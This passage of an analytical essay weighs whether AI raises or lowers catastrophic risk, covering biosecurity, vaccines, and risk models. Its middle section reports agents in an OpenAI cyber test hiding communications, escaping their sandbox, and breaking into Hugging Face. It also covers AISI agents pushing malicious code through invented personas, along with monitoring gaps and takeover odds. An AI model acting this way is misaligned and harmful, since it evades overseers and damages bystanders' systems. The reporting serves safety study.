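The main gap in the US rules on synthetic DNA is that private companies and individuals do not have to comply, and NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms from biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought that a determined buyer could exploit some of its wording. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover the many DNA synthesis machines laboratories already own, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering new DNA. The policy also applies only within the United States, although *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

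Screening can deter or expose an attacker even though it cannot stop every dangerous order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to be screening by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a particular order, 28% of all suppliers would still let it through. Monrad and colleagues therefore want to keep it unclear which suppliers those are. Someone choosing at random would have a 72% chance of failing at the first attempt, and under the new policy the authorities could hear about the attempt.

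### Noticing an outbreak sooner

If prevention fails, the next defence is to find the disease early. In the example where infections double every five days, a government that acts ten days sooner faces a quarter as many cases.

People shed many viruses before they see a doctor, so laboratories can look for them in sewage. The cheapest tests look for one known virus at a time. Reading all the genetic material in a sample costs more but can also reveal an unexpected virus. Sampling the air is harder. The United States has run BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities, since 2003. Staff collect the filters by hand, results can take more than a day, and the tests cover only a short list of known agents.

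AI suits part of this work well. A sewage sample contains billions of genetic fragments, nearly all of them harmless, and software can search them for the few that look new or engineered. Homeland Security Newswire describes a model that its developer, the start-up Radical Numerics, says can identify both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection. But software cannot find a virus that is missing from the sample, and 100 infected people in a city of millions leave very little trace. Somebody has to pay for sampling in many places, year after year, even though most of them will find nothing.

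Governments also have to act on the warning. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Most European governments did not impose strict measures until the middle of March, wasting more time than the few weeks a better detector might have gained.

### What the Covid-19 vaccine took

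AI ought to give defenders the most obvious advantage in vaccine design, but design took up little of the time needed to develop Moderna's vaccine, one of the fastest ever developed.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the sequence | 11 January | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle the design | 13 January | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 65 |
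| Trial of 30,000 volunteers begins | 27 July | 198 |
| First results from that trial | 16 November | 310 |
| US regulator authorises the vaccine | 18 December | 342 |

If AI had produced the design instantly, the vaccine would have arrived two days earlier. The other 340 days were spent making and checking the first doses, testing for safety, choosing a dose, and waiting to see whether vaccinated people caught the disease less often. AI can help plan a trial and analyse its results, but it cannot shorten the wait for volunteers to catch the disease or for a side effect that takes two months to appear.

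The two days are slightly misleading, because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which part of the virus to target. With a less familiar pathogen, design could take much longer, and AI could save more time. There is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of work, and the main obstacle has been design rather than trials or factories. So AI may matter most in preparing vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak.

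After authorisation, the vaccines still had to be made and delivered. Governments had saved months by paying companies to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021, and many people elsewhere had refused one. The Hoover Institution says that a country without its own factories might have to rely on an adversary for treatments. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that the vaccines still prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. But a vaccine that arrives after eleven months would be poor protection against a pathogen that could do most of its harm in three.

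Drugs face the same limit. One of the most useful treatments for Covid-19 was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, but it took a large British trial to show, in June 2020, that it reduced deaths among the sickest patients. AI could propose thousands of new and old drugs for the next disease, but most would fail, and hospitals can test only a few at a time. Maintainers of open-source software had a similar problem with AI-generated bug reports.

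The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would require trial sites and factories on standby as well as better vaccine design. Taking 100 days instead of 342 would be a great improvement, but in the example where infections double every five days, 100 infections would still become about 105 million in that time.

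Much of the new money is going into AI and research. According to *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and try to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The aim of OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, as quoted in The Course Correct, is to "advance defensive acceleration in biology". These are pledges and aims, and a detector in daily use or a factory that can switch to a new vaccine within weeks would be better evidence of progress. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) also argues for several layers of protection, since no single one is enough.

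### Protection that works whatever the pathogen

The strongest argument against pessimism about biology relies on equipment that has little to do with AI. A good mask works against anything that travels through the air, whereas defenders can't finish a vaccine until they know which virus they face. Esvelt made this argument in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), which proposed protective equipment for essential workers and lights that kill germs indoors. People can put these defences in place years before an attack, rather than having to develop them while a disease spreads.

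An outbreak shrinks when each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average. Suppose each would normally infect three. If cleaner air stops half of those infections and masks stop half of the rest, that number falls to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. Weaker measures can still slow the spread. If they only lengthened the doubling time from five days to ten, 100 infections would grow to about 100,000 in 100 days instead of 105 million. The delay could leave enough time for a vaccine that would otherwise come too late.

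Equipment to protect people from airborne disease exists. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles in a standard test, though it has to fit well. Fans and filters can remove particles from a room, and far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that kills germs but barely penetrates human skin. In a room-sized test chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that these lamps cut the level of airborne bacteria by about 98%. The effect on infections will be smaller, because in places such as restaurants two people may sit half a metre apart. Researchers still need to measure that effect where people live and work.

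Filters and lamps do not stop diseases that spread through food, water or insect bites, and few people would wear a respirator at home with their family. These protections would also do little against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Amodei describes a 2024 warning from prominent scientists that someone could plausibly create them within one to a few decades. Natural enzymes might be unable to break them down, so they could spread through soil and crops as well as people, and the best protection is for nobody to make them.

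For airborne diseases, the larger obstacle is that nobody is required to buy protective equipment. Hospitals ran short of masks in the spring of 2020, and a stockpile large enough to prevent that would sit unused in most years. A café owner who cleans the air pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the customers would otherwise have infected. AI could help design cheaper germicidal lamps or run ventilation more efficiently, but someone would still have to pay for the equipment. Governments could set standards for indoor air, as they already do for drinking water, and reducing colds and flu would be a reason to do so even without an attack.

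## Using AI to stop dangerous AI

A warhead can explode by accident, and a government can launch one by mistake, but a warhead cannot choose a target and launch itself. Deterrence works on the people who must give or carry out the order. An AI agent given one task can start another that nobody assigned, and its operator may be as surprised as its victim. In that case there is no attacker to deter, although the operator should have been more careful.

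In software and biology, the claim that good AI will stop bad AI is mostly about people, since attackers and defenders have similar tools and the outcome depends on who uses them better and sooner. But if an AI system can itself become the attacker, every system that defenders add might also misbehave. Missile defence doesn't carry this risk, because an interceptor that misses a warhead does not become a threat to the defenders. LeCun's plan to build a second machine to destroy a dangerous one therefore requires some reason to trust the second machine.

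### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could break into software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with reduced safeguards, on virtual computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

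The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw as the test required. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared service for installing software, which also gave them a way onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used this improvised message board. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

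About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the test. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the damage to customers was limited to five datasets, all apparently connected with this test or a similar one.

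Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's scoring program did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

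Some agents noticed that the attack was out of bounds and left. One called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another paused, writing that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. An agent like that would make a poor guard, however good its initial judgement, because a message from an agent it didn't know was enough to override that judgement.

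### Detection and containment

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the pattern in those alerts revealed the break-in. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. They also used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

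The investigators had first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they did not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. So Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Hugging Face still did not know whose agents it was investigating.

OpenAI was slower, although the agents were its own. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the same behaviour in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the software service. They shut it down and repaired it, and the cyber tests resumed two days later. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was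 affected.

Two days later, unusual activity inside OpenAI's network triggered another alert, which started the investigation that connected the two cases. The files the agents had stored elsewhere included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already cancelled. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and cut the test machines off from the network. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every model in the research model's family, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

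AI tools helped to detect and explain the attack, but only after the attackers had spent most of a weekend inside Hugging Face. A defending AI did not defeat the attacking one. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and people ended what remained of it by closing accounts and switching off machines.

OpenAI has software that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to trouble, but it was not running that software on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that a separate AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, and it's easier to catch an attack one has already studied. Staff would also have had to respond better than they did to the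 alert in June.

Even the outside investigation relied on AI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

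### A second case

A smaller incident came to light at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) the same month. AISI ran seven models through simulated computer networks 122 times. The developers' cyber filters were off and AISI, unlike OpenAI, had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

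In the worst case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected odd traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They have found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI warns against reading too much into the count, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and the task instructions were sometimes faulty. It also cannot say how likely such behaviour is outside tests. But agents from a second developer have now done something similar in a different organisation's test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions,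 breaking out of tests or faking results.

The maintainer's refusal supports ordinary caution rather than AI defence. Mythos 5 comes from the same family as the model that Anthropic's partners used to find thousands of flaws in their own software, so the most useful models for defence may be closely related to the most harmful ones.

### Numbers, computers and the law

The case for AI defenders does not require every system to behave well. A police force can keep order even when some people are criminals and a few officers are corrupt, because most people cooperate with it and it has more resources than any gang. Well-behaved AI systems might have the same advantages over dangerous ones.

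Safe agents could far outnumber dangerous ones. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were in some cases at least 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. If that holds elsewhere, dangerous agents should be rare in ordinary use. The July figures are weaker evidence. Most of OpenAI's agents did not join the attack, but most also never found the message board, so nobody knows what they would have done if they had.

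Defenders are also likely to have more computing power. The July agents could work on such a scale only because OpenAI ran them on its own machines. An escaped agent would have to steal or rent computers, and each theft or payment might expose it. Defenders can buy computing power openly or be given it. METR's team, for example, used about $400,000 worth, which OpenAI supplied free.

The help that defenders can legally get from others may matter most. OpenAI learned what its agents had done because the victims and the companies involved could compare evidence. GitHub, the site where AISI's agent had posted its code, helped remove what the agent left behind. JFrog, which makes the software service that OpenAI's agents took over, worked with OpenAI to test repairs. A rogue system can get help from people only by deceiving, paying or threatening them, and an honest defender can warn them.

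### Training better-behaved models

AI might also make AI systems more trustworthy in the first place. Alignment research aims to do this by making models do what their developers and users intend. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, tested whether AI could do some of that research by itself.

The researchers chose ten common failures and, for each, a small model to repair. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

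Each method was scored by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's good behaviour from 60% of the time to 90% closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and their results were combined so that a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
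| Reward hacking | Exploits the way someone measures success | 96% |
| Deception | States what it has privately treated as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
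| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements also showed up on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. On deception, their ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents' best methods over several runs. But the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could make more than 150 attempts, which partly explains the difference.

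In another experiment relevant to whether weaker systems can control stronger ones, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a method that closed 65% of the gap, nearly as much as the 72% closed by the version Anthropic released.

These are good results for a narrow problem. A failure can be "mitigated" without being removed, and on four of the ten the agents closed less than half the gap. The researchers chose failures that public tests can measure, so that they could judge what worked by a score instead of relying on a fallible person, but some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. The ten include cheating, which set off the July attack, but not hundreds of agents organising to cheat together. Anthropic has separately found that teams of agents produce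 more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. The August study also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is when OpenAI's research model picked up some of its worst habits.

Anthropic also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%), including some in which an agent hid a step that broke the rules. The program that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because this model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that later models might not.

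### Defenders that fail together

When a model checks its own copies, the main weakness of relying on numbers is that the copies can all share a blind spot. A thousand such copies will all miss the same dangerous action, just as missile interceptors can all target the same decoy. Unlike an interceptor, an AI defender may also help the attacker.

Agents can help one another without planning to. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, one agent left public offers of collaboration, and later agents reused its accounts. If a defending system treats other agents' messages as instructions, an attacker may be able to recruit it.

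One natural remedy is to use defenders from different developers and give each a narrow job with few powers. Hugging Face did the first by accident when it used a Chinese model against an attack by an American one. Mixing developers should help, but nobody knows how much, because developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, which may give them similar faults. Developers can also tell models to distrust unauthorised messages, and OpenAI is now training its models to do so. Defenders can look for shared flaws whether AI progress is slow or fast, but slow progress gives them more time to find one before it matters.

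### Rules that only one side follows

Defenders have to obey laws that an AI system outside its operator's control can ignore. The July agents worked partly through an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. If Hugging Face's software had attacked the machines being used against it, it could have damaged a bystander's property and broken the same law as the attacker. The filters that delayed Hugging Face's investigation were another constraint that applied to the defender but not the attacker. Defenders also have to keep their services running, which makes them reluctant to disconnect a machine on suspicion.

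But the law also gives defenders powers. A company can switch off its own data centre, and a court can order another company to do the same, which is far more effective than hacking back. These powers only help if someone is willing to use them. OpenAI could have stopped the July attack before it began, but stopping a test causes delay, and its staff did not yet understand what they were seeing. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

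Legal penalties might make developers more careful. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A jury convicted Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, under that law. A conviction would probably be harder to get in OpenAI's case, because its staff did not mean their agents to leave the test, while Morris released his worm on purpose.

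The imbalance in rules exists now and does not depend on sudden progress. Governments can reduce it by giving investigators better access and by clarifying the authority to shut systems down.

### One success, and the speed of progress

A defence that works nearly every time may not be enough if a single failure is irreversible. A small chance of failure adds up over many attempts, just as the yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over time, and copies of an AI agent can make attempts far faster than people can.

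However, a catastrophe would take many steps, and defenders would have a chance to notice each one. Suppose an AI system needs ten steps to take over, and monitors have a 50% chance of spotting each. If staff stop the system at the first alert, it has about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten. If they act on only one alert in five, the chance of stopping it at each step falls to 10%, and it completes all ten about 35% of the time. OpenAI's record before the July attack was closer to the second case. Reliable shutdowns are therefore at least as urgent as better monitors.

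The arithmetic also depends on the monitors understanding what they see, and they may not if the dangerous system is the strongest one. Developers test their newest models with safeguards off before anyone else has them, so the most capable system in the world may for a time be one of the least supervised. During those weeks of testing, the equally powerful defender that LeCun imagined may not exist.

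A weaker defender can still win if it has enough other advantages, such as complete records, more computers and control of the power supply. The experiment with Sonnet 5 is mildly encouraging, but the two models were close in ability and the stronger one was not resisting. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) separates the question of what to do once models become smarter than people from the question of whether safety research can keep up, and neither study answers the first question.

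This objection depends more than any other on how suddenly AI improves. If models improve in small steps, a dangerous new one will face thousands of slightly older systems that people have had months to test, and its first mistakes will probably be small enough to learn from. If one model leaps far ahead, the older systems may not detect what it is doing, and having many of them will help little. Sudden progress also increases the danger of a single irreversible success, because the first serious failure could come from a system already able to do irreversible harm.

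One of the investigators of the July attack gave a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", though the second case came to light within weeks. But warnings help only if developers change what they do before a more capable system makes the same kind of mistake, and in OpenAI's case the warnings had started in May.

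## Whether AI makes life more dangerous overall

People who ask whether AI makes life more dangerous may have different dangers in mind. Some mean the everyday risk that a particular person will die this year from illness, accident or crime. Others mean the risk of a global catastrophe or of human extinction. AI could lower one of these risks while raising another, so two people can give opposite answers and both be right. The answer for each risk can also change with time, since a technology may be dangerous for ten years and protective for the next ninety.

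### Everyday safety and rare disasters

The best case for AI in everyday safety comes from medicine. In a trial in Taiwan, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) had an AI system read the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of almost 16,000 hospital patients. For a randomly chosen half, the system warned the doctor when it rated a patient's risk of dying as high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that half had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% interval for the relative reduction in the death rate ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be small.

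About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 600,000 lives a year. Suppose it also added a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that killed 800 million people. That would kill 800,000 people a year on average, more than AI saved. But there would be a 99% chance of getting through ten years without the catastrophe, and the records would then show six million lives saved and none lost. Health statistics can therefore show that AI makes ordinary years safer, but they are almost no use for measuring the risk of rare disasters.

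AI could also lower the risk of a global catastrophe while raising the risk of extinction. If it helped officers recognise false alarms, it might prevent a nuclear war that would have killed billions of people but left billions alive. But the same progress might add a smaller chance of losing control of AI, which could kill everyone.

### Adding up the risks

For any one of these dangers, the accounting is simple:

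risk with AI = risk without AI + risk AI adds − risk AI removes

AI may raise the risk of a pandemic by helping someone design a virus, and may lower it by helping someone else detect one. AI can't remove more risk than would exist without it, but there is no similar limit on how much it can add.

Suppose the risk of a global catastrophe without AI is 0.2% a year. Suppose that with AI the total risk is 1% a year for ten years, while the technology is new and defences are poor, and 0.05% a year after that. These numbers are invented. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 50 years is about 90% without AI and 89% with it. Over 100 years it is 82% without AI and 86% with it.

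The paths with and without AI cross after about 64 years. AI adds 0.8 percentage points of risk a year for ten years, or eight points in all. It then removes 0.15 points a year, so offsetting the added risk takes a little over 53 more years. Someone aged 60 would probably be worse off with AI, while a child born near the end of the first decade would be better off.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

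| Change | No catastrophe in 100 years, without AI | No catastrophe in 100 years, with AI | Paths cross after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 86% | 64 years |
| Risk without AI is 0.1% | 90% | 86% | 191 years |
| Risk without AI is 0.4% | 67% | 86% | 27 years |
| Early risk with AI is 0.5% | 82% | 91% | 30 years |
| Early risk with AI is 2% | 82% | 78% | 131 years |
| Later risk with AI is 0.025% | 82% | 88% | 56 years |
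| Later risk with AI is 0.1% | 82% | 83% | 90 years |

Over a century, the risk without AI affects the result most. Halving it puts AI four points behind, and doubling it puts AI 19 points ahead. This input gets little attention in arguments about AI and is hard to estimate. Even for nuclear war, the record since 1945 is consistent with a yearly risk of either 1% or 0.1%.

The early risk is the second most important factor, and people disagree about it far more than about the first. If it is 2% a year, AI makes the century more dangerous overall, even though it makes every year after the tenth much safer. The later risk matters less, as long as it falls well below the risk without AI. If it stayed at 0.2%, the later years would never offset the added danger of the first decade.

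### Whether faster progress shortens the danger

The example assumes that the danger passes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which is about existential risk from technology in general, gives an economic reason why it might.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the area under a graph of yearly risk over time. If the risk never falls towards zero, X is infinite and a catastrophe is eventually certain. If the risk falls fast enough for X to be finite, faster progress makes X smaller, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Halting progress does not help in the long run, since a world that stays at today's level of technology faces today's risk every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a setback that returns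 the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

In their second model, the risk might fall because a society can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and their future is worth more, so they choose more safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

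The result depends on γ, a number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, whereas if γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that models in which richer societies turn towards safety seem consistent with the data.

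Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated this with γ at 1.5 and a yearly risk that is about 0.1% today and peaks in roughly 25 years. In the simulation, the chance of long-term survival was about 65%, and a sudden jump of ten years' progress raised it by only 0.7 percentage points. They picked some of the inputs to make the graph clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

Whether faster AI progress lowers the total risk depends largely on whether the danger comes from having the technology or from developing it. In the invented example, a yearly risk of 1% over the dangerous decade leaves a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If developers made the same progress in five years and the yearly risk stayed at 1%, that chance would rise to 95%. But if each new model carries its own risk, developing the same models in half the time doubles the yearly risk to 2%, and the chance stays at 90%. If haste also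 makes developers careless and the yearly risk rises to 3%, the chance falls to 86%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed has an ambiguous effect on risk from development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing new models, so at least some of the risk from AI seems to come from development.

Their result also requires protective technologies to keep pace with dangerous ones, and governments to respond sensibly. In one of their examples, safety improves at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. A commenter on an early draft, in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of a rival can make governments fund dangerous technology however rich they are. The Cold War supports this objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads while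 both were getting richer.

Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth, which is compatible with the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, because progress in their model lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. In a later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

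### How much risk the gains could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's possible benefits. He points out that the large gains and the large risks probably go together, because an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, he says AI could matter more than electricity but might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

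In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1%. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so another year of AI is worth the risk. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

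How long people should run the AI depends on γ. If γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start, because the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%. Nobody knows the risk accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%, so the model is a poor guide to when to stop.

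Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble, taken once. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting for different gains.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has an upper limit. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, since people are then trading one chance of dying against another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when γ is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

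The high figures in the last column assume that AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. No trial comes close to supporting this. Lin and colleagues measured about a sixth fewer deaths over three months, among people who were already in hospital. Jones also shows that, if AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the distant future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because a planner who adds up years of life will accept a huge risk to double everyone's lifespan. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt this method, and Jones himself finds some of the results for low γ unappealing.

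People would also reasonably disagree about the gamble. Jones notes that the poor gain more from extra consumption, so they should be willing to take larger risks for it than the rich. But everyone faces the same risk of extinction, and nobody can opt out. The companies taking the gamble are mostly in rich countries.

### When attackers have a moderate advantage

Jones's models contain no rival states. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They found that a moderate advantage for attackers is the worst case in this model.

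If defence is very strong, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As attack gets easier, each state must spend more to keep the peace, until peace breaks down. Extra weapons do most to improve a state's chance of winning when attack and defence are evenly matched, so wars near that point use up the most resources and tend to drag on. If attack becomes easier still, striking first matters more than having the larger army, and wars are short and decisive. Bressler and colleagues cite Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none could hold much territory. New weapons and better organisation then let three leaders unify the country, and peace lasted for more than 250 years.

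AI could therefore do harm without giving attackers an overwhelming advantage. If it only weakened strong defences, states might pay for larger armies and still fight longer wars. In the model, conditions improve again when attackers have an overwhelming advantage, because a quick victory removes the loser and ends the need for arms. That is little comfort when a war could cause a global catastrophe, since an engineered disease can spread to the winner's population too. Leaders also misjudge the balance between attack and defence. Bressler and colleagues list several invasions that were meant to be swift but turned into years of attrition, including Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia in 1914 and Iraq's on Iran in 1980.

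### What forecasters expect

The models need estimates of risk, and the largest attempt to collect them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table compares the AI estimates, reported in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, with the tournament's estimates for nuclear weapons. All are medians for the period up to 2100.

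| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. For the years up to 2030, they put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% they gave for an AI catastrophe. The experts ranked AI first for both outcomes by 2100, but the comparison is weaker because AI experts estimated the risk from AI and nuclear experts estimated the risk from nuclear weapons.

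The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey in May and June 2026 that asked about AI catastrophes in two possible worlds. In one, AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

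| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
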